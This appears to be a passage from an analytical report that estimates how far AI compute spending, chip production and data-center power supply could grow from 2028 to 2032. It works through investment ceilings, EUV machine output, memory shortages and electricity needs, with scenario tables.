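The paper then supposes that in each year from 2028, there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size the next year. In 2028, companies would invest $1.7 trillion in anticipation. In 2029, they would want to invest $5.8 trillion, about 4% of world output, if the jump comes that year, and only $0.7 trillion if it doesn't. However, the $5.8 trillion assumes they can build everything at once. In a more realistic version, they close a third of the gap each year, which brings investment in 2029 down to about $2.4 trillion.

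Human-level AI might be a much larger change than one such jump. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Amodei would add $52 trillion a year to output, equivalent to roughly three further jumps. After two jumps, companies would spend $3.2 trillion a year just to replace worn-out equipment. If a third jump raised this spending by the same factor, it would reach $8.6 trillion a year, or 5.4% of world output in 2031.

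The method assumes that companies aren't wasting their money, but the paper discusses two ways they might be. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were when telecoms companies laid too much fiber in the late 1990s. Or each company may be investing as if it will win the whole market, when only one can. The model also assumes that companies can raise as much money as they like at a 15% return, so it estimates how much they would want to spend, which may be more than investors would finance.

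Growth models do a similar calculation for the whole economy. GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, looks for the path of investment that gives people the most consumption over time when more compute lets AI automate more tasks. A simple version is possible with Wachter and Wachter's numbers. When the stock of equipment is steady, a company that maximizes its value reinvests a fixed part of the income that goes to capital:

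0.25 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 62.5%

They assume that capital receives a third of the AI sector's income, so AI spending is about 21% of the sector's output. In their scenarios for 2030, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy, so AI spending would be between 1.7% and 8% of total output. But the one-third share comes from an economy in which people do most of the work. If AI did the work, more of the income would go to the chips' owners, and higher investment would be worthwhile.

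The range of estimates is wide because maximum spending depends mostly on how much of the economy AI takes over. A growth model can convert an assumption about that share into a spending figure, but the assumption has to come from outside the model.

### Borrowing limits

Even if a data center will pay for itself, someone has to finance it first. The largest cloud companies now spend more than their operating cash flow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, therefore predicts that firms will rely more on debt, especially private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

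Several of these sources use an estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. As Van Nieuwerburgh describes it, large cloud companies' additional computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside investors. Debt would supply about $1.15 trillion, including $800 billion of private credit. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites a similar total and says that the companies will generate only half of it in cash. On TrendForce's figures, the nine companies will have spent $2.9 trillion by the end of 2027, a year earlier than Morgan Stanley estimated.

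The cloud companies would need a lot of outside money to reach the higher ceilings. As a rough estimate, suppose their operating cash flow is about $800 billion in 2026 and grows by half, to $1.2 trillion, by 2028. If they spend $2.4 trillion in 2028, they need another $1.2 trillion from outside in that year alone, about as much as Morgan Stanley expected them to borrow over four years. If they spend $6.9 trillion, they need $5.7 trillion from outside, more than all private fixed investment in the United States in 2026. Lenders seem unlikely to provide that unless AI revenue has already grown enormously.

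The amount lenders are willing to risk on a few borrowers would probably limit AI spending more than higher interest rates would. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI transition could raise the return investors require by about 3.5 percentage points in total. In their model, this would reduce the equipment companies want by only about 12%, because most of the yearly cost of a chip is depreciation. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft estimates that debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of data center buildings and power infrastructure, and repayment depends on a small number of tenants. If one large AI company failed, many lenders would find out at once how much of their lending had depended on it.

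The Bank of England has warned that AI borrowing is adding to risks in the financial system. In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements called the risks to financial stability moderate, but said share prices were far higher than debt markets implied. These warnings suggest that the limit on AI spending could fall suddenly if investors lost confidence in the boom, because companies could no longer sell shares or borrow on good terms.

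AI spending also competes with other investment. US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22% and office construction fell 13%, after adjusting for costs. AI surely didn't cause all of that, but the US economy is already near full employment, so further growth in AI spending will push up interest rates and reduce other investment. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so spending 5% of output on AI would take about a fifth of all investment. People could make room for this by saving more, but they would have to consume less.

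### Caps in earlier forecasts

Forecasters have been estimating caps on AI spending for years, and comparing those caps with actual spending is a useful check. The comparison requires care because the best-known caps apply to the cost of a single training run, which is a tiny part of total capital expenditure.

In *Bio Anchors* (2020), a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years. She capped it at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, by analogy with projects like the Manhattan Project. According to Davidson, spending in that forecast grows only 3% a year after it reaches about $200 billion. At Cotra's pace, spending reaches that level around 2040.

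Cotra's assumption can be checked against OpenAI's Abilene system, which costs about $25 billion. A training run that occupies the system for three and a half months of a four-year life uses about $1.8 billion of equipment. The assumption gives $1.4 billion for 2026, in 2020 dollars, so it was nearly right. But the nine cloud companies are spending more than 500 times the cost of that run, and nearly three times the 1% cap. The cap is not a limit on total spending, and anyone who read it as one would have expected the boom to end sooner.

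Davidson's cap was higher, at about 1% of *world* output for one run, or $1.3 trillion today. Even if a single run took a fifth of all AI spending, the total would be 5% of world output. Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on AI compute would double about every three years once investors recognized AI's potential, based partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. That rate was much too slow, as capital expenditure at the five US companies grew fivefold from 2023 to 2026 instead of doubling.

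A forecast based on earlier technology booms did no better. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considered growth like that of the second industrial revolution, the personal computer and the dot-com boom. In its most aggressive scenario, cumulative capital spending on generative AI reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. Counting only their spending from 2025 on, the nine companies will probably pass that total during 2027, though not all of that spending goes on generative AI.

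Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast investors would raise AI spending, which is a reason to doubt any estimated ceiling just above the current level. This record is weaker evidence against a ceiling of 5% or 10% of world output, because raising spending from 0.2% to 1% of output takes much less from the rest of the economy than raising it from 2% to 10%.

### Ceilings for the end of 2028

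The table gives three ceilings for 2028, when world output would be about $138 trillion. In the first headroom column, spending stays at its 2027 level of $1.5 trillion. In the second, it grows 60% to $2.4 trillion. The last column uses Gartner's broader total, which would reach $3.7 trillion if it kept growing 53% a year.

| Ceiling | Share of world output | Amount | Headroom at $1.5 trillion | Headroom at $2.4 trillion | Headroom at $3.7 trillion |
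|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.24% | $3.1 trillion | 2.1 | 1.3 | Below 1 |
| Middle | 5% | $6.9 trillion | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| High | 10% | $13.8 trillion | 9.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The low ceiling takes the share of output spent on railroads during the railroad boom and applies it to the whole world. This ceiling would be plausible if investors saw human-level AI arrive but doubted that its owners could earn much from it, or if lenders had recently lost money on data centers. After a financial crisis, the ceiling could be lower still. If it were below $2.4 trillion, spending would stop growing before human-level AI arrived, and headroom would be one.

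At the middle ceiling, AI spending would take up a fifth of world investment, and AI companies would need to earn profits equal to about a sixth of the world's labor income. Wachter and Wachter's model gives similar amounts. In it, companies want to invest 4% of world output after one further jump in productivity, and about 5.4% on replacement alone after three. The middle ceiling seems the best single guess, but only if investors believe the revenue is coming, because they would not finance that much spending on today's revenue.

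For spending to reach the high ceiling of 10% of world output, AI would have to earn nearly a third of the world's labor income, or governments would have to pay for a large part of the buildout. Spending that much is possible, since the United States spent a far larger share of its output on defense in the Second World War. But it would take about 40% of the world's investment, far more than any private boom has taken.

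If spending stays on its current trend, the middle ceiling gives headroom of 2.9, close to the 3.1 from the first rough calculation. The 2.9 figure slightly overstates the room left on the day human-level AI arrives, because spending that grows 60% a year is about a quarter above the year's average by the end of December. Using year-end rates for both spending and the ceiling lowers headroom to 2.3, which 60% growth would use up in about two years.

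Headroom also depends on the baseline: switching from TrendForce's total to Gartner's reduces it by a third, even though actual spending is the same. To interpret a claim that AI spending can still grow threefold, readers therefore need to know which total it starts from.

### How proof of human-level AI could raise the ceiling

Once human-level AI exists, investors no longer have to guess whether it is possible. Wachter and Wachter's model illustrates how much this could matter. When the chance of another jump in productivity rises from almost nothing to 50%, the value of the equipment that companies want rises from $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion, before productivity has improved. When the jump comes, that value rises to $8.0 trillion. The ceiling on AI spending could therefore move up several times within a few years, even if the overall economy grows no faster.

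How much spending changes when human-level AI arrives depends on what investors believed beforehand. If they are already confident in 2028 that human-level AI is a year away, spending will already be high and will change little when it arrives. If they think AI is a bubble, the arrival of human-level AI could set off a rush to invest. There may also be no single moment that proves it has arrived. Companies might argue for a year about whether a system does the work of a professional, and investors would raise spending gradually as the revenue came in.

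Governments could also raise the limit on spending, though a project on the scale of Apollo would add little. Epoch AI estimates that such a project, at 0.8% of US GDP, would come to about $244 billion, a tenth of what the nine companies would spend in 2028 on their current trend. To raise the limit substantially, governments would have to do much more, such as guarantee the companies' debts or raise taxes to buy data centers directly. They would be most likely to do so if they thought a rival country was about to gain a decisive military advantage. A frightened government might instead restrict new data centers, in which case actual spending would fall below what investors were willing to pay.

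Because new capacity takes time to build, much of the extra money from investors or governments would at first go toward paying higher prices for the same chips.

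## Estimating how fast the supply of AI chips can grow

In the running example, the middle spending ceiling for 2028 is $6.9 trillion. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks fabs and data centers, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a gigawatt of data center costs roughly $50 billion, including its chips. At that price, $6.9 trillion would pay for 138 gigawatts of new capacity in one year. The chip industry probably couldn't make enough AI chips for that in 2028, even if it made nothing else. It is short of machines, factory space and memory, and more spending would take years to relieve those shortages.

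### How companies make an AI chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimeters across. It adds and removes thin layers of material in thousands of steps, then cuts the disc into chips. Each layer gets its pattern through lithography, in which the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and a machine shines light onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. One exposure of the whole wafer is called a pass. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. The newest AI processors are made with what the industry calls the 3-nanometer process (smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer patterns). A 3-nanometer wafer needs about 70 passes, 20 of them on an EUV machine.

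The processor also needs fast memory beside it. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, is too slow, so memory makers stack DRAM chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By Patel's figures, one stack of the latest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge moves at most 0.13 terabytes a second. But a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces three or four gigabytes of memory for phones and laptops.

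Packaging then joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. Packaging was the main bottleneck a few years ago, but it is much simpler than making the chips, and suppliers expanded it quickly. Clean rooms, the halls where fabs process wafers, are harder to add. They must be so free of dust that fans replace all the air every three seconds. Building a fab takes two to three years.

### From EUV machines to gigawatts

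Patel estimates the most AI chips the world could make by counting EUV machines. A gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 of DRAM. The 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes (55,000 × 20), and the others bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

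passes per machine per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / 590,000 = 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5 EUV machines, which can print the chips for one new gigawatt every year. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, a fortieth of the $50 billion price of a one-gigawatt data center, and they work for many years. If buyers could order more of them, EUV machines would never delay a data center that expensive.

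The breakdown also implies that memory accounts for roughly 40% of the passes, or about five per DRAM wafer. Since processors and memory use the same machines, a company can't fix a shortage of one without taking machines from the other.

Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are already in use. If ASML delivers 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030, there will be about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that is enough to make 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week in 2030 would take about a quarter of that capacity.

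The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit because it assumes that every machine makes only AI chips. It also assumes that each machine starts producing the day it leaves the factory. ASML builds each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it on several planes and spends many months reassembling it at the customer's fab, so a machine that ships in autumn 2030 will print few chips that year.

The next table gives the yearly output of 700 EUV machines for different shares of their capacity used for AI chips. The last column assumes that newer processes need a quarter more EUV passes per wafer, for both processors and memory, so a gigawatt of AI chips takes 4.4 machines.

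| AI's share of EUV machines | Output at 3.5 machines per gigawatt | Output at 4.4 machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 GW | 160 GW |
| 75% | 150 GW | 120 GW |
| 50% | 100 GW | 80 GW |
| 25% | 50 GW | 40 GW |

AI's present share is probably near the bottom of the table. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new data center capacity in the United States in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips for it would occupy 70 machines, about a quarter of those in use. This estimate is rough. It leaves out other countries, which makes the share too low, but many of the chips going into data centers in 2026 come from older processes with fewer EUV passes, so 3.5 machines per gigawatt is too high.

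*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forecast of how AI might develop if compute growth slows after about 2032, argues that the computing power the world adds each year would grow only about as fast as the number of EUV machines. Its reasoning is that each new process uses more EUV passes per wafer, while transistors no longer shrink much from one process to the next, so each wafer won't hold much more computing power to offset the extra passes. The argument seems right about the direction, but it leaves out that the machines are getting faster.

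### How many machines ASML will make

Published figures for ASML's output differ, partly because ASML has kept raising its plans. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Duprey's *One Factory to Rule Them All* gives somewhat different numbers.

| Year | Patel, March 2026 | Duprey | ASML, July 2026 |
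|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 48 | |
| 2026 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| 2028 | about 87, if growth is even | | 110, under study |
| 2030 | just over 100 | | |

ASML's figures are the best guide to the next two years because the company has already received nearly all its orders for 2027. The figures exclude High NA, a newer and more expensive type of EUV machine. Intel began using High NA in 2026 for some layers of a laptop processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

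By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase planned for 2028. Some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML began building a second large campus in September. However, Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that interest in a future order does not guarantee a sale, and customers can still change their forecasts before delivery.

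ASML may therefore reach Patel's 2030 level in 2028. Patel had good reasons to expect slower growth. Each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes, probably with fewer than a thousand specialists, and the whole supply chain includes over ten thousand companies. But ASML found that it could make 110 machines a year in its existing clean rooms by using the space better, as its managers told analysts in a July call (transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). Any estimate for 2032 should have wide error bars, because a limit that seemed firm in March had changed by July.

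Still, faster deliveries raise chip output only slowly, because output depends on all the machines in use. ASML's plans would increase the number of machines from 275 at the beginning of 2026 to 340 at the end of that year, 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028. Deliveries would grow about 30% a year, but the total would grow about 25% a year.

ASML expects the machines it delivers in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than those delivered in 2026, because it will deliver 30% more of them and the new models are faster. It also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs. With the new machines and the upgrades, the industry's total capacity for EUV passes might grow 30% a year or a little more. The total computing power of AI chips is currently growing far faster, at 2.5x a year, because AI has also been taking a larger share of wafers and designers have been getting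 more computing power out of each wafer.

### What is in short supply now

Patel named clean rooms as the biggest bottleneck for 2026 and 2027, with EUV machines becoming the biggest in 2028 or 2029. In early 2026, chipmakers had no room for more tools, whether from ASML or other equipment makers.

Memory makers had the least room, partly because they lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. In 2024 SemiAnalysis argued that reasoning models, which work through long chains of text, would need far more memory. The demand took about a year to raise prices, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. Their new fabs won't add much until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, they have been getting more output from existing buildings, and Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that made older types of chip.

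Processor wafers are scarce too. When Google realized in late 2025 that it needed many more of its own AI chips, TSMC said its 2026 capacity was sold out and that Google might get 5% to 10% more. Nvidia had ordered earlier and committed to purchases it couldn't cancel. The interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

It is less clear how long the shortage of clean rooms will last. A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* objected that TSMC was short of space in 2026 and 2027 because of a mistake it would surely not repeat in 2028 and 2029. The reply was that EUV machines matter more than TSMC's buildings. ASML's October statement supports both points. Chipmakers are unlikely to ask for more machines than they expect to have room for, so the unmet demand suggests that they are building plenty of clean rooms and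 that machines will become the tighter limit by 2028, or even in 2027.

### Why more money need not buy more chips

When suppliers can't make more of something for a year or two, extra spending raises its price. Suppose investors react to human-level AI by tripling their spending within a year, while chip output grows 45%. Buyers would then get only 45% more compute and pay about twice as much per chip (3 / 1.45 ≈ 2.1).

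Memory prices in 2026 are an example. Patel estimated that the price of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM rose from $3 or $4 to about $12, which added $100 to the cost of the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone. He expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again. In July, ASML's managers said a shortage was driving up the prices of ordinary memory and HBM.

These increases take up a large part of AI budgets. Patel estimates that 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 goes to memory, which is $180 billion. If memory prices doubled and the companies bought the same equipment, their bill would rise to $780 billion. Their capital expenditure would grow by 30%, but they would have no more compute.

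Rental prices for older chips also reflect scarcity. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and used to rent for about $2 on a typical long contract. Patel calculates that it would rent for around $1 in 2026 if buyers could get as many newer chips as they wanted, because newer chips do far more for the money. Instead, some AI labs signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. Labs can also earn more from the same chip with better models, so they will pay more for it.

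Some suppliers don't raise prices during a shortage. TSMC had kept its prices steady as of March, and ASML has never raised the price of a machine by more than its capabilities improved, according to Patel. Their chips and machines go first to the customers who ordered earliest. But ASML's finance chief said in July that the market now gave the company more freedom on pricing, and that long lead times would delay the effect. If ASML and TSMC charged as much as buyers would pay, AI companies would at first spend more without getting more compute.

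High prices eventually bring new supply because they give chipmakers a reason to build and the cash to do it. In the running example, fabs started the month after human-level AI arrived would open around the beginning of 2031 at the earliest. If memory makers reacted as slowly as they did after 2024, the new fabs would open in 2032 or later. The supply available in 2029 and 2030 will therefore depend mostly on what chipmakers believed in 2026 and 2027. Many of them were cautious because they had lived through earlier booms and busts. According to Patel, each supplier in the chain plans for somewhat less demand than its customers report, and in some cases for half. That caution protects suppliers if the AI boom collapses, but it would leave the world short of chips if human-level AI arrived on schedule.

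### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

The fastest way to get more AI chips is still to outbid phone and PC makers for wafers, and the shift of wafers to AI chips is well under way. Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Annual smartphone sales had fallen from about 1.4 billion to 1.1 billion by March 2026, when SemiAnalysis projected that expensive memory might cut them to 800 million that year and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

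Patel claims that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up, which is hard to reconcile with the statement later in the same interview that consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand. The later statement fits better with the rough calculation above, in which AI uses a quarter of EUV capacity. If that calculation is right, AI could still triple or quadruple its share.

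Several things would slow or limit the shift. Cheap phones disappear first, and they contain less memory than expensive ones, so halving the number of phones frees less than half of their memory. A company can't quickly convert a processor fab to make DRAM or the reverse, so the supply of AI chips is limited by whichever is scarcer, processors or memory. TSMC also prefers to reserve some capacity for ordinary processors because it expects steadier demand for them. Data centers need ordinary processors and networking chips too, so AI chips' share of production can't reach 100%.

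### Older processes

Fabs could also make AI chips on the 7-nanometer process, which can use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that ASML makes in larger numbers. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts ASML's planned output of its most advanced DUV machines at 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028, up from 130 in 2026. The memory would still need EUV machines, so the switch would cut the number needed per gigawatt by a little over half.

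Patel's interviewer suggested that old fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts this way. The Nvidia A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, does about a third as many operations per second as a recent chip when both use the same number format. Some of that difference comes from the recent chip's better design, which a new 7-nanometer chip could copy.

Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because large models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. In one comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran two Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, although raw speed alone would suggest two or three times. But Patel acknowledges that both generations are made with the same process, so this example mostly shows how much design and networking matter. Designers could transfer some of those gains, but not all, to 7-nanometer chips. Patel's broader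 point still holds, because older processes fit less computing on each chip, so more data has to travel between chips, and they use more power for the same work. Companies would probably turn to older processes only if compute became so valuable that even inefficient chips were profitable, which could happen with human-level AI.

### Chinese production without EUV

China can't buy EUV machines, and its fabs make 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines from ASML. Patel expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps about 100 a year, but says the number is a wild guess. China may also have working EUV machines by then, though not in large numbers. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and took another five to seven years to get it into mass production. If China took as long, its EUV chips would reach high volume in the mid-2030s.

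Chinese production therefore adds little to the estimate for 2028 to 2032. It could matter a lot if human-level AI arrives in 2035 or later, since China has many engineers working on the problem and a government willing to pay. Patel thinks China could then outproduce the other chipmaking countries combined, but he considers any forecast that far ahead very uncertain.

### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk proposes a fab in Texas, called Terafab, to supply his own companies, and Intel is in early discussions about it. The fab would cover about 100 million square feet and eventually make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of chips a year, five times Patel's upper limit for the whole world in 2030. Bernstein analysts estimate that this much capacity would cost between $5 trillion and $13 trillion, according to Duprey. At the middle spending ceiling, that is roughly one or two years of world AI spending at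 the 2028 rate.

If the world can afford the data centers to hold new AI chips, it can also afford the fabs to make them. Each gigawatt of yearly chip output requires $5 billion to $13 billion of fabs, while buyers pay about $50 billion for every gigawatt they install. Enough fabs to add 100 gigawatts a year would cost $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion once, while the data centers would cost $5 trillion every year.

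Terafab's harder problem is getting enough EUV machines. Duprey suggests it might need as many as 400 at full scale. That looks far too low, because at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, a terawatt would take 3,500, including almost 1,900 for processors alone. Even 400 is more than ASML plans to deliver from 2026 to 2028.

The first stage is more realistic. Musk is aiming for 100,000 wafers a month. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would provide the processors for about 22 gigawatts a year. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two, but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process like TSMC's, which is built on decades of accumulated knowledge. Intel, which already has advanced processes, might help with that. But as long as the supply of EUV machines limits chip production, every machine that goes to Terafab is one that TSMC, Samsung or a memory maker doesn't get. Terafab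 would add to world supply mainly if its orders led ASML to expand faster.

### Yearly additions from 2028 to 2032

The table below combines these estimates for the running example. It starts with 275 EUV machines at the beginning of 2026 and uses ASML's planned deliveries through 2027. To allow for installation, it counts only machines delivered by the start of each year. It uses 3.5 machines per gigawatt throughout, which assumes that faster machines make up for the extra passes in newer processes. It leaves out any help that human-level AI might give in building fabs and machines.

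| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines delivered in 2028 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Growth in deliveries after 2028 | None | 10% a year | 30% a year |
| AI's share of machines in 2028 | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of machines in 2032 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **New AI chips in 2028** | 36 GW | 49 GW | 73 GW |
| **New AI chips in 2030** | 63 GW | 94 GW | 136 GW |
| **New AI chips in 2032** | 94 GW | 160 GW | 253 GW |

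The middle case starts from a 40% share because spending on its current trend would buy about that much in 2028, when $2.4 trillion would pay for 48 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt. If newer processes need 25% more passes and the machines get no faster, the 2032 figures fall by 20%.

The low and high cases differ by more than a factor of two, but yearly additions grow by 27% to 36% a year in all three cases. If computing power per gigawatt also grows about 1.2x a year, the computing power of new chips grows about 1.6x a year in the middle case. This is close to the chip-area method's estimate of 1.56x for growth after the boom, and well below today's 2.5x.

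All 425 machines available at the start of 2028 could make at most 121 gigawatts of AI chips that year, less than the 138 gigawatts that the middle spending ceiling would pay for. So even if spending had room to grow 2.9-fold, the number of chips could not grow that much at once. By 2032, the middle case's 160 gigawatts would cost $8 trillion, or nearly 5% of world output, so from then on money might limit growth as much as machines do.

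A rush of investment at the end of 2028 could still speed up AI chip production by pushing other buyers out of the market. If AI's share of the machines rose from 40% to 80% by 2030, fabs would make 150 gigawatts of AI chips that year instead of 94. That would be about three times as much as in 2028, but it depends on phones and PCs still using a large part of the world's fabs when human-level AI arrives. If AI already had 80% of the machines in 2028, output in 2030 could be only about one and a half times the 2028 level, because nearly all the growth would have to come from new machines.

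## Estimating limits from electricity and construction time

In the middle case of the running example, fabs make 49 gigawatts of AI chips in 2028 and 160 gigawatts in 2032. Those chips can't be used until there are data centers to hold them and electricity to run them. Power plants and data centers are simpler to build than fabs, but also take years.

### Turning a chip forecast into a power requirement

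Patel's gigawatts count only the power that the servers draw. Cooling, transmission and conversion take another 20% to 30%, according to Patel. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses similar ratios of total power to server power, about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A reasonable average is:

power needed at the site = power drawn by the servers × 1.3

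Forecasters can also estimate AI's power demand from chip sales. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking and cooling. By this method, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Actual use is lower because the chips don't all run at full power at once.

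Power companies also need spare generators. Grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak times, so the last column below divides by 0.8.

| Year | New AI chips, middle case | Power needed at the site | Gas plants needed to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 49 GW | 64 GW | 80 GW |
| 2030 | 94 GW | 122 GW | 153 GW |
| 2032 | 160 GW | 208 GW | 260 GW |

These are large numbers even for the whole world. Changemakr Asia's *Global Electricity Demand Set to Accelerate Through 2027* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts world electricity consumption of about 30,700 terawatt-hours a year, growing 3.8% in 2027. That growth equals an average of about 130 gigawatts of extra supply each year. New AI chips would need about half that much in 2028 and more than one and a half times that much in 2032.

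The problem is worse in the United States, which has over 70% of AI data centers. If it keeps that share, it would need about 45 gigawatts for new AI chips in 2028. In 2025 it added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage for all purposes, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, and much of that was solar panels and batteries, which supply far less than their rated power when averaged over a day.

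China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar in the same year. Even if only a fifth of that were available as steady power, it would be enough for all the world's new AI chips in 2028. After touring China's AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote on X that people there treat energy as a given (Fortune, 2025). But China lacks chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of the country's largest, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the biggest American site, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

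The IEA expects much less growth than the chip forecast implies. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), it projects that electricity use by all data centers will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, an increase of 53 gigawatts in average power. The middle case would require about 350 gigawatts of new power over the same years, more than six times as much. Data centers seldom run at full power, but that could explain only part of the gap. The IEA also assumes that shortages will hold back the boom, while in the running example investors see human-level AI coming and fabs shift a growing share of their output to AI.

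### Ways of adding power

Most data center companies would rather buy grid power, but they may have to wait years for a connection. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power plants, batteries and large users, were stuck in connection queues worldwide in early 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. American utilities now wait four or five years for transformers, up from 24 to 30 months before the boom, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The Information reported that at OpenAI's Abilene site, the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings until it had new transmission lines.

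The existing US grid could power more data centers, because utilities build it for the hottest days of the year and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. If data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it in peak hours, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, according to a study cited in Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). Cutting 1% would free 126 gigawatts. Patel suggests that batteries and rarely used backup plants could free about 200 gigawatts by covering the peaks, but this is largely the same spare capacity, so it can't be added to the study's figures. Google has agreed to reduce demand when needed in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried this on a scale close to 76 gigawatts.

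Natural gas is the main source of new supply. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make about 85% of gas turbines, and Patel's interviewer put their combined potential output at 60 gigawatts a year. Orders rose 70% in 2025. A small turbine takes 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and a large, efficient plant takes 36 to 48 months. If a company ordered turbines the month after human-level AI arrived in the running example, small turbines would start running in the second half of 2030 and large plants in 2032. According to Patel, Google's capital expenditure for 2026 already includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

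Companies that can't wait for a grid connection can generate power on site with converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines or fuel cells. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Patel tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of data center orders, and expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to use power generated on site.

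The IEA is far more cautious and expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centers by 2030. It found that about a fifth of the planned US projects had started clearing land or building. It also doubts that on-site power is faster at scale, given the turbine shortage. By its calculations, these sites need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they use. Piston engines and fuel cells avoid the turbine shortage, but many of the orders Patel counts may never become working plants.

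On-site power is expensive, though not compared with chips. A large gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel says data center companies could pay up to $3,500 for alternatives. A data center with one gigawatt of servers needs 1.3 gigawatts at the site, which takes nearly 2 gigawatts of generators with 50% spare capacity. At $3,500 per kilowatt, those generators cost $6.8 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for ordinary gas plants. The difference adds about 9% to the data center's $50 billion cost.

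Solar panels with batteries could also bypass the grid. An off-grid site might take around two years, compared with five to seven for a solar farm that waits for a grid connection. But a data center that draws one gigawatt would need about 150 square kilometers of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. Each gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers, and Epoch AI counts only a fifth of US solar capacity as usable for data centers. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

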